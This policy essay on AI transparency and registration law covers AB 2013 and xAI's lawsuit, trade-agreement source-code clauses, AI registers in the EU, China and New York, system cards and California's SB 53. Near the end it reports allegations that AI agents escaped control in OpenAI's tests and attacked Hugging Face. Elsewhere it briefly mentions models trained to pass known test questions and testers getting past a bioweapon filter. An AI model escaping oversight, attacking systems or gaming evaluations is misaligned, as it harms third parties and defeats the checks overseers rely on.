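The main recent lawsuit by an AI company against a disclosure law, xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, is purely about secrecy. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover such things as the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The law does not require developers to publish their weights or code.

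xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its complaint has two main parts: that California is taking its property without compensation, and that the state is forcing it to speak. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI asked a federal appeals court on 18 November to reverse this, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. In April, xAI had also sued to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, again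 on constitutional grounds, according to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*.

The property claim depends on whether the law requires anyone to give up a trade secret. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries, and that OpenAI's is particularly general. If California accepts these, xAI will find it hard to argue that its own summary must reveal something valuable. But a summary vague enough to protect a company's secrets may not be very useful to the public. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on a particular drawing. The summary might identify a dataset and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI's best point may be that the law covers models released as far back as January 2022, before anyone could have known about the requirement.

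American courts usually let governments require businesses to publish uncontroversial facts. In its speech claim, xAI argues that this rule should apply only to preventing deceptive advertising, or at most to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj thinks that if this argument succeeds, it could threaten other AI transparency laws and common disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. California told the appeals court that AB 2013 serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

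Legislators can reduce the trade-secret problem by having companies send sensitive details to a regulator instead of publishing them, or by allowing redactions. California's SB 53 lets frontier AI developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, so the public has to trust that they have removed nothing else.

### Source code in trade agreements

Governments have also used trade agreements to restrict their own power to demand source code. They did so largely to stop countries from making foreign companies hand over their code as a condition of entering a market.

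Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, gives source code strong protection. None of the three governments may require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software whose owner is from one of the other two countries. A regulator or court may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, subject to safeguards against leaks.

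If a Canadian agency suspected an American screening tool of discrimination, this exception would let it ask for the code. It is less clear whether Canada could require every foreign developer to file its code before selling anything, since a routine filing may not count as a specific examination. Scherer's certification scheme might escape the ban, because developers could sell their systems without a certificate and accept the greater legal risk.

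Other trade agreements set different limits on when governments can demand source code. The clause in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It lets governments require changes to code that breaks the law but, unlike USMCA, has no express exception for regulators' investigations. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has a broader ban, with exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect users' safety online. Governments can also rely on general exceptions in these agreements, for instance to protect privacy, though they may have to defend their demands if another member challenges them.

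These clauses don't stop a government from demanding code from its own country's companies, or from asking for code as part of a contract when it buys software, as Houston could have done with SAS. They also may not cover a model's weights, the most informative part of a modern AI system. USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result, which doesn't obviously describe a file of weights. But a company could argue that the weights are an essential part of the algorithm.

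The United States did more than any other country to promote such clauses, but its support has weakened. In October 2023 it withdrew its backing for one in World Trade Organization talks on electronic commerce, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies. The text produced by those talks in 2024 does not include the clause.

### When confidentiality is justified

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, but many of these are reasons against publication and don't rule out showing the material to an examiner who must keep it confidential.

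The most common reason companies give for secrecy is to protect their investment. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model may get little return if competitors can copy it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that secrecy matters more because other forms of intellectual property offer AI technology relatively little protection. This is a strong argument against publishing a closed model's weights or the exact recipe for its training data, but a weak one against disclosing that a hospital uses the model to screen applicants.

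Trade secrecy also does not rule out confidential inspection. Staff of EU data protection authorities, for example, have a legal duty of secrecy that continues after they leave. An inspector could still take valuable knowledge to a competitor, but companies already face that risk with their own staff. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that it said former xAI employees had passed on. A federal judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*).

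The risk of theft justifies tighter limits on access to a model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. A developer that wants to keep its model closed therefore has a good case against some kinds of inspection, as well as against publishing the weights. An agency that collected copies from every frontier developer would be a very attractive target for spies. But examiners can work with the weights on the developer's own computers, so the risk affects where and how they should work. It doesn't justify withholding prompts or test results, and it doesn't apply to a developer that has already released its weights.

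Publishing some safety information could do harm. For example, a public report that described a reliable way around the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons would help the people the filter is meant to stop. The developer should keep the method out of public reports, at least until it has fixed the weakness, but it could still publish that testers got past the filter and how often. Examiners need the full details to tell whether the repair works. It makes sense to limit access to the most dangerous material to a few people with security clearance, but hiding it from all outsiders would leave the developer as the only judge of its own safeguards.

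People may also game a system once they know how it works. Applicants who knew which phrases the hospital's tool rewarded could fill their CVs with them. The seriousness of this risk depends on how easily people can change what the system measures. An applicant can rewrite a CV in minutes, but Loomis could not have undone his twelve earlier arrests if Northpointe had published its formula. Gaming is therefore a poor excuse for keeping a formula secret when it relies mainly on a person's past, although people could answer some COMPAS questions falsely, such as those about drug use.

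Developers who know an examiner's questions beforehand can train a model to answer them well without making it any safer in general. This is a reason for the examiner to keep the questions secret from the company.

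## Registration of AI systems and their developers

Few of these reasons for secrecy apply to the most basic facts about the hospital's screening tool: that it exists, what it is for and who sells it. Governments usually collect such facts through registration, which means entering a system or its developer in a list that an authority keeps.

Other industries have long had registries, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes several. Food producers that supply the American market give the Food and Drug Administration their address, contact details and types of food. Chemical suppliers in the EU must register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year and submit safety data. A company that incorporates must name someone to accept legal papers on its behalf, so that people it harms know where to send a lawsuit.

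### Registration, permission and approval

Registration differs from licensing and certification. A licence is permission to carry out an activity, and an authority can refuse or revoke it. A certificate records that somebody has examined a product and found it meets a standard, as Scherer's proposed agency would have done. An authority that only keeps a register does not vouch for the systems listed in it, so the hospital's tool could have a complete and accurate entry and still reject applicants unfairly.

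Registering a product can be hard to distinguish from asking permission to sell it, because a law may forbid sales until the company has registered. Whatever the law calls the process, the company is asking for permission only if officials can turn down a complete and truthful entry.

China's "filing" rules show the difference between a register and a licence. Under provisions announced in 2021, companies must report algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". According to McKernon and colleagues, they must submit the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The algorithm is already running by then, so this is mostly a register. Since August 2023, generative AI services for the public have faced a stricter procedure that is much closer to a licence. The company submits a safety assessment, officials try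 out the model, and the service may not open to the public until officials accept the filing.

The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 748 a year later. These totals are a poor guide to how many models Chinese companies have, because a company doesn't have to file a model that only its own staff use. The totals also reflect what the government wants to control, which McKernon and colleagues describe as generative AI's effect on public opinion.

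McKernon and colleagues want a register without any licensing or compulsory safety standards. They argue that licences work well in mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and know which precautions to require. In their view, AI safety tests were too immature for that in 2024, and licensing would have slowed releases and provoked the industry while enforcing standards whose effects nobody understood. They say their register is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list measures governments could later build on it, including licences, restricted access to the most powerful models, audits and compulsory off-switches. That list might worry developers, although each measure would require a separate decision by lawmakers.

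### What obliges a company to register

The United States came close to having a federal register of frontier models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to notify the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Developers of powerful models that could have both civilian and military uses had to report their training plans, their protection against theft, who owned the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

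In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect these reports every quarter, covering the past three months and plans for the next six. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The reporting duty was unusual because it began with training, so it would have covered models that a company never released.

New York will start a narrower register on 1 January 2027. From that date, the state's RAISE Act will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and is valid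 for two years or until ownership changes. The companies that file share the office's running costs. The Act covers safety plans and incident reports separately.

This register lists developers rather than models. It will give officials a contact after an accident, but they could have guessed most of the names without it. It won't include the hospital's software supplier or a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million.

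The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires two lists. A company whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP in training must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risks. The second list is a database of high-risk systems, which are classified by what people use them for, regardless of computing power.

| Register | What triggers an entry | Main contents | Who can read it | Consequence of not registering |
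|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database | Putting a system for a listed use on the market | Provider, purpose, inputs, operating logic, instructions | The public, apart from police, migration and border entries | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China, algorithms | Launching an algorithm that could influence public opinion | Provider, field of use, self-assessment | Officials, with a summary for the public | Warning, suspension of updates or a small fine |
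| China, generative AI | Planning to open a service to the public | Safety assessment and test material | Officials, with a public list of accepted services | The service may not open |
| New York, from 2027 | Being a large developer of frontier models | Owners, addresses, contacts | The state office | The company may not operate a frontier model in the state |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training above a computing threshold | Training plans, security, test results | The federal government | No final rule settled this |
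| McKernon and colleagues' proposal | Giving the public access to a model above a threshold | Developer, size, data, computing power, security, tests | Mainly the government | Fine set as a share of turnover, and loss of customers |

The condition that triggers registration largely determines which systems go unregistered. A rule that applies only from public release doesn't cover systems while they are used only internally, and one based on computing power excludes nearly all recruitment tools.

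### A proposed register of frontier models

McKernon and colleagues make a much more detailed proposal than most. Each country would keep its own register in a format other countries could also use, and developers would have to register a qualifying model before giving the public access to it.

A model would qualify if it passed any one of four thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation
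- at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or parts of words) of training data
- at least 10¹² parameters in use while the model runs
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the model was trained mainly on data about a dangerous field or had shown that it could make dangerous work in that field easier

The dangerous fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and the ability of an AI to copy or improve itself.

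The entry would identify a legally responsible company and give its contact details. It would also cover the model's size and general design, the computing power and hardware behind it, the type and origin of its training data, whether its weights are public, how the developer protects the model from theft, what tests it has had, and how the developer monitors it after release. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report only information they already have. The register would be confidential enough to protect trade secrets.

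The proposal also has to define what counts as a new model, the same problem that makes AI systems hard to count. GPT-3 began as a family of eight models, and by 2024 at least fifty had that name. Registering each one separately would create too much paperwork for both the developer and the agency, so the proposal adapts a rule for drugs. The Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer register different strengths of a drug together if the active ingredient is the same. An AI developer would similarly register a family of models together and fully describe only the most capable versions. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by a set margin, such as 20% in size, training computation or data. Otherwise, the developer would only have to list its name.

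If a developer registers a model trained with 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an update at 1.1 × 10²⁶ would need only a name, while one at 1.3 × 10²⁶ would need a full entry. But if each version is compared with the one before, as the wording suggests, a developer could release a series of updates that each used 19% more computation. After four of them, the model would have used twice as much computation as the registered one without needing a second full entry. The proposal limits this by requiring a new family for any model released more than two years after the first registration. It would be simpler to measure every update against the last full entry. The proposal also requires developers to check their entries twice a year, because quarterly checks seemed too burdensome and yearly ones too slow.

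Saving work would give developers another reason to put all their models into one family. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would hold every model in a family to the rules for its most capable member. A company that put a small chatbot in the same family as its strongest model would have to guard both equally well.

Their most useful enforcement idea may be that governments, besides fining developers that fail to register, would require businesses to check that a frontier model is on the register before using it. A developer that stayed off the list would lose customers, and the agency would not have to find every offender itself. This would work well for the hospital's supplier, which rents its model from a known company, but it would do much less to stop someone from downloading an unregistered open-weight model and running it privately.

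The proposal also leaves out internal deployment. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if it escapes control in testing or its weights are stolen, but they chose to require registration only at public release because earlier entries would be less accurate and would include many models that are later abandoned. They think governments should eventually look at models during development, as they do with clinical trials. Registration at release was a reasonable compromise for a first register, but it means the agency could learn last about models that a developer keeps for itself.

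### Computing thresholds and their shelf life

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts and add up the total afterwards. More computation also tends to produce a more capable model. Tests of what a model can do would measure danger more directly, but McKernon and colleagues judged that these tests were not good enough for deciding who must register.

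A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. One set of thresholds excluded every model released before January 2024, and when it was chosen, no existing model reached the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American order. Within a year, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computation, so a new model just below the threshold may be more dangerous than an old one above it.

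Governments can revise the threshold. McKernon and colleagues expected to adjust theirs continually and eventually to supplement or replace it with capability tests. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, includes this procedure. An agency still has to notice that the threshold is out of date, and a company that has just escaped a duty will probably oppose lowering it.

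None of these adjustments would make computing power a good test for the hospital's tool. GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured White names in the tests by Gao and colleagues, was far from the frontier by 2026. A threshold can pick out a few developers whose models deserve attention before release, but officials have to ask what software is for if they want to find recruitment tools that may discriminate.

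### The EU's high-risk category

The AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment area includes systems meant to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk, but it doesn't go into this database.

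The EU's AI Act requires a provider to register itself and its system before selling the system, wherever the provider is based. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section the public cannot see, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

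The database mostly lists products, not the organisations that use them. The hospital must register its own use of the tool only if it is a public authority. If it is private, an applicant who found the tool in the database could not tell whether the hospital used it. In the earlier example, the database might list all 80 products but only the public-sector share of the 4,800 installations. The standard entry also has no field for the underlying model, so if researchers discovered that a particular model was biased, officials could not simply search the database for every product that uses it.

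Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. To qualify, the system must carry out a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like someone's performance at work.

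The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system anyway.

### Two recruitment tools under Article 6(3)

Suppose the hospital asks each applicant for a CV, a bookkeeping certificate and two references. A software company sells it a tool that checks whether all four documents are attached and puts the application in a "complete" or "incomplete" folder. The tool filters job applications, so it falls within a listed area. But it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't evaluate the applicants. The Act's preamble gives similar examples, such as sorting incoming documents into categories and spotting duplicate applications. The company can reasonably conclude that its tool isn't high-risk. It then documents that conclusion and makes a short entry in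 the database.

A second tool scores each of the 900 applicants for suitability and ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50. This is profiling, because the tool evaluates how well each person is likely to do the job. The provider must therefore make a full entry, even if it considers the tool's task preparatory because a person makes the final choice. It must also meet the rest of the high-risk rules, including duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

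Small changes could alter the first tool's classification. If it also marked applications as incomplete when it found gaps in an applicant's employment history, it would be evaluating careers, and it might disadvantage parents who had taken time off. The hospital could have the same effect by automatically rejecting everyone in the "incomplete" folder, while the software company's entry would still describe a harmless sorting tool. If the instructions had told recruiters to check that folder by hand, the hospital would arguably have changed the tool's purpose and could take on the duties of a provider.

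Suppose the second provider wrongly claims the exemption. An inspector could quickly spot the contradiction if the provider gives the purpose as "ranks job applicants" and the ground for exemption as "preparatory task", but would need to see its reasoning if the stated purpose is "helps recruiters organise applications". The law lets authorities fine a provider that deliberately misclassifies a system to avoid the rules, and directs them to use the database when choosing what to check. Self-classification is therefore harder to abuse than it looks, as long as the company has to leave a visible record and somebody reads it.

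Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The guidelines should help with borderline tools, but the provider will still make the initial classification.

### The dispute over exempt systems

The requirement to register exempt systems, which creates a visible record of them, was nearly dropped before anyone had to comply. In October 2025 EAIF (2025), an industry group, argued that companies should not have to register these systems. On 19 November the European Commission proposed removing the requirement in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), reasoning that the systems pose no significant risk and that registering them would therefore be a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have to document their assessments and hand them over on request. Connect Europe and GSMA, two telecommunications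 industry groups, supported the change, according to Niestadt (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The EU's data protection bodies opposed it. EDPB and EDPS (2026) warned that it would weaken accountability and give providers an "undesirable incentive" to claim exemptions they didn't deserve to avoid public scrutiny. They also thought it would make systems harder to trace and harder for buyers to check, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Consumer groups and the Standing Committee of European Doctors also wanted to keep registration. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, supported most of the Commission's package but said a provider's decision to exempt itself should not stay entirely internal. It suggested that providers register such decisions or notify national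 authorities where necessary.

In February 2026, 60 organisations and individuals wrote to EU lawmakers to defend the registration duty. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, announced the letter and said that the change risked turning the AI Act into a form of self-regulation. EDRi also pointed out that companies would gain little. The Commission estimates that registration takes a company two and a half hours of work, which costs about €100.

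The Commission expected the change to affect at most 1,485 companies and save them a total of €148,500 a year. It estimated that its whole package of AI amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million, so this change accounted for at most about 0.05% of the savings. The figure of 1,485 depends on several guesses, including that a third of the companies that use AI also develop it and that a fifth of high-risk systems would qualify for the exemption. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the burden would be small.

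More fundamentally, the Commission's main argument is flawed because it relies on providers' own judgment that exempt systems pose no significant risk. Some of those providers will be wrong, and the registration entry exists partly so that others can find their mistakes. The power to request documents doesn't replace the entry because, as EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) notes, authorities would not necessarily have known which providers had exempted themselves, and therefore whom to ask.

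Registering exempt systems has drawbacks. An honest provider of the sorting tool gains nothing from appearing in a database of high-risk systems, and thousands of trivial entries could make the important ones harder to find. A filter that separates exempt systems from the rest would largely solve these problems.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that kept the duty to register these systems. The final text calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the required entry. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that providers must still document their assessments.

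The provider of the sorting tool must still give its contact details, the tool's name, purpose and status, and which of the four conditions it relies on. It no longer has to summarise why the tool meets that condition or list the countries where it sells the tool. EDRi objects to both cuts because they make it harder for outsiders to question an exemption or track a system across countries. Removing the summary seems especially hard to justify, since the provider has to write the full reasoning anyway and could shorten it in minutes. An inspector or journalist would need that summary to catch a ranking tool with a vague description. Without the list of countries, a Dutch authority cannot tell from the entry whether the tool is sold in the Netherlands.

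The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the high-risk rules. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted to link the start to the availability of technical standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The rules for systems in the listed areas, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Registration depends on the classification rules in Article 6, so in practice providers of recruitment tools can also wait until December 2027 to register.

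Many existing tools may stay out of the database for longer. If a system is already on the market by then, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. EDRi warns that this rewards providers for selling their systems before the deadline. A company that launched the ranking tool in November 2027 and left its design largely unchanged might never have to register it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a public hospital's tool would eventually be covered, but the same tool in a private hospital might not be.

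### How complete are existing registers?

It is too early to know how well companies will fill in the EU database, but several governments have tried to list the AI that their own departments use. This should be easier, because a government can give its departments orders and the departments have no competitors to keep information from.

New York City set up what McKernon and colleagues call the first significant register, under a 2019 mayoral order. It covered tools that came from complex data analysis, supported agencies' decisions and had a material effect on the public. Each condition leaves an agency some room to decide that a tool doesn't count. At first, entries listed little more than the agency and the tool's name, purpose, function and date of first use. The city later added details such as the type of model and its training data.

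The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register. Registration was not yet compulsory, and the government had given priority to algorithms with a large effect on citizens. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, so they could hardly have known which ones deserved priority.

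The UK's experience suggests that making registration compulsory isn't enough to get systems registered. Central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024. By January 2025 the public website had only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. There was no reliable total to compare this with, but 37% of the 87 government bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 said they were already using AI.

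American federal agencies have had to compile yearly inventories of their AI since an executive order of December 2020. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, checked them in 2023. Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information. Some entries should not have been there. For example, the Department of Homeland Security listed two uses of AI in cybersecurity, but officials then told the auditors that one of them wasn't AI.

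Agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024. Some of the increase probably came from better reporting, as it did in the surveys of AI projects.

These examples suggest that a legal duty alone does not produce a complete list. The problem may be smaller among companies, though, because a provider that ignores the EU's register could be fined up to €15 million, whereas a department that ignores its government's register is rarely punished. But companies also have more reason to hide a system, since admitting that a product is high-risk brings many expensive duties, while a department gains little by hiding a tool. Whether companies register will depend largely on how likely they think they are to get caught.

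In the Netherlands and the United States, auditors found gaps in the lists by comparing them with other sources, such as a survey or the agencies' own accounts. An authority in the EU could check recruitment tools the same way. It could sample job advertisements, ask the employers which software they use, and look for each product in the database. A hundred employers would be enough to show whether most products were missing. The authority could then read the entries for the products it found, starting with those whose providers had exempted themselves. This would take a small team a few weeks and wouldn't require access to code or weights.

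Buyers could also encourage suppliers to register. If a hospital refused to consider any screening tool without a registry entry, the supplier would have a reason to register even without an inspector. The hospital could also check whether the supplier had described the tool's purpose to the authorities in the same way as to its customers.

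## What companies publish about their systems

The hospital would learn little more from even a complete register than who makes its screening tool and what the tool is for. To learn how the tool or its underlying model performs, the hospital mostly has to rely on disclosure, meaning statements that companies make to the public or an authority about their own systems or practices.

A company's public statements can differ a lot from what it tells officials. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it alleged that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Confidential filings may include things a company would never publish, but only a few officials can question them, whereas anyone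 can check a public statement against other evidence.

Statements about a model also need different evidence from statements about a company's conduct. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help making a weapon, an outsider with access to the model can repeat the test. If the developer says it tests every model for a month before release, an outsider would instead have to look at the company's records or talk to its staff.

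### System cards and other documents

A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It typically describes what the model can do, which dangers the developer tested for, what the tests found and which safeguards the developer added. It often doesn't say how thorough the testing was.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 developers disclosed about their main models. Twelve published results from capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results with the model. Only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data. This matters because a model trained on the questions can do well from memory.

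Even a careful system card has limited value for the hospital. The developer may have tested its model for racial bias in hiring, but not with the software company's prompts or the hospital's cut-off score. In the tests by Karvonen and Marks, adding realistic details of this kind made apparently fair models biased.

A missing passage is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the company enforced its usage rules. Software and human reviewers looked for violations, and users who persisted could be warned, suspended or banned. The card for o3, a later model, had much less on the subject. Readers can't tell from the two cards whether OpenAI changed its enforcement or only its description of it.

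A safety framework describes a company's policies more than any one model. It sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what precautions it will take. Readers can use it to identify the company's promises and to challenge the company if evidence shows it has broken them. The framework does not show that the company keeps its promises or that its danger thresholds are sensible.

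A training-data summary lists the kinds and main sources of the data behind a model. The EU's template, for instance, asks large developers to name the top 10% of internet domains they collected material from, ranked by the amount of content. The owner of a big news site could probably find out from the summary whether a developer had used the site's content, but the owner of a small blog might not. The summary does not show how the model will behave, for example how it will treat a job applicant.

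The term "transparency report" has no settled meaning. Wan and colleagues use it for a company's answers to their questionnaire. California law uses it for a document that a developer must publish with each new frontier model.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. The hospital's software supplier is therefore exempt unless it uses that much computing power itself. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with similar duties, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and New York's RAISE Act adds the register of developers.

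According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a smaller frontier developer's transparency report needs only a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can put all this in a system card.

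A large developer must also publish the framework itself. The law lists ten topics it must cover, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects its weights from theft, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its internal use of models. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

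The law requires the company to follow its own framework but doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. This makes published promises enforceable, which is an improvement on voluntary frameworks, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague.

"Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident in which a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. It would not cover a hiring tool that discriminated against thousands of people.

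A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a new model while it uses the model only internally. But large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries, or reports of serious incidents, through the state's public records law.

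Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Ordinary readers see only the published version, but a prosecutor could later compare it with the full one.

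No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers. A developer with revenue of $400 million has the same duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the state would need another law to fine it.

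False statements by companies may go undetected. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an example of the approach in its title, which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check these claims, and that the state will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

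ARI's description fits the text of the law better. Officials receive and review reports, but the law doesn't require audits or give officials a routine way to inspect models. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, but the governor vetoed it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions".

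### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers far more models. Guidelines from the European Commission generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Epoch AI had counted hundreds of models above that level by 2025. A company that adapts somebody else's model normally takes on the Act's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, so the hospital's supplier would probably not be covered here either.

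A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose systemic risk. Only the training data summary has to be public. The hospital's software supplier should therefore get documentation about the model it rents, but the hospital and its applicants have no right to see it.

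A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation. When Wan and colleagues were writing, seven of the 13 companies they studied had signed all of it, xAI had signed part and five had not signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

The Act protects trade secrets mainly by limiting what providers must publish. The training-data summary should be broad in scope but needn't be technically detailed, and officials must keep the rest confidential. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules or for answering a request with incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, and California would have to prove hundreds of violations to reach a similar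 sum.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of what a government can do about safety statements it considers false. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days in July 2026, during OpenAI's tests. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices.

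OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

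According to Xinhua, California is suing OpenAI under its public-nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both laws are older and much broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but the state is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to take away any profits from the alleged violations.

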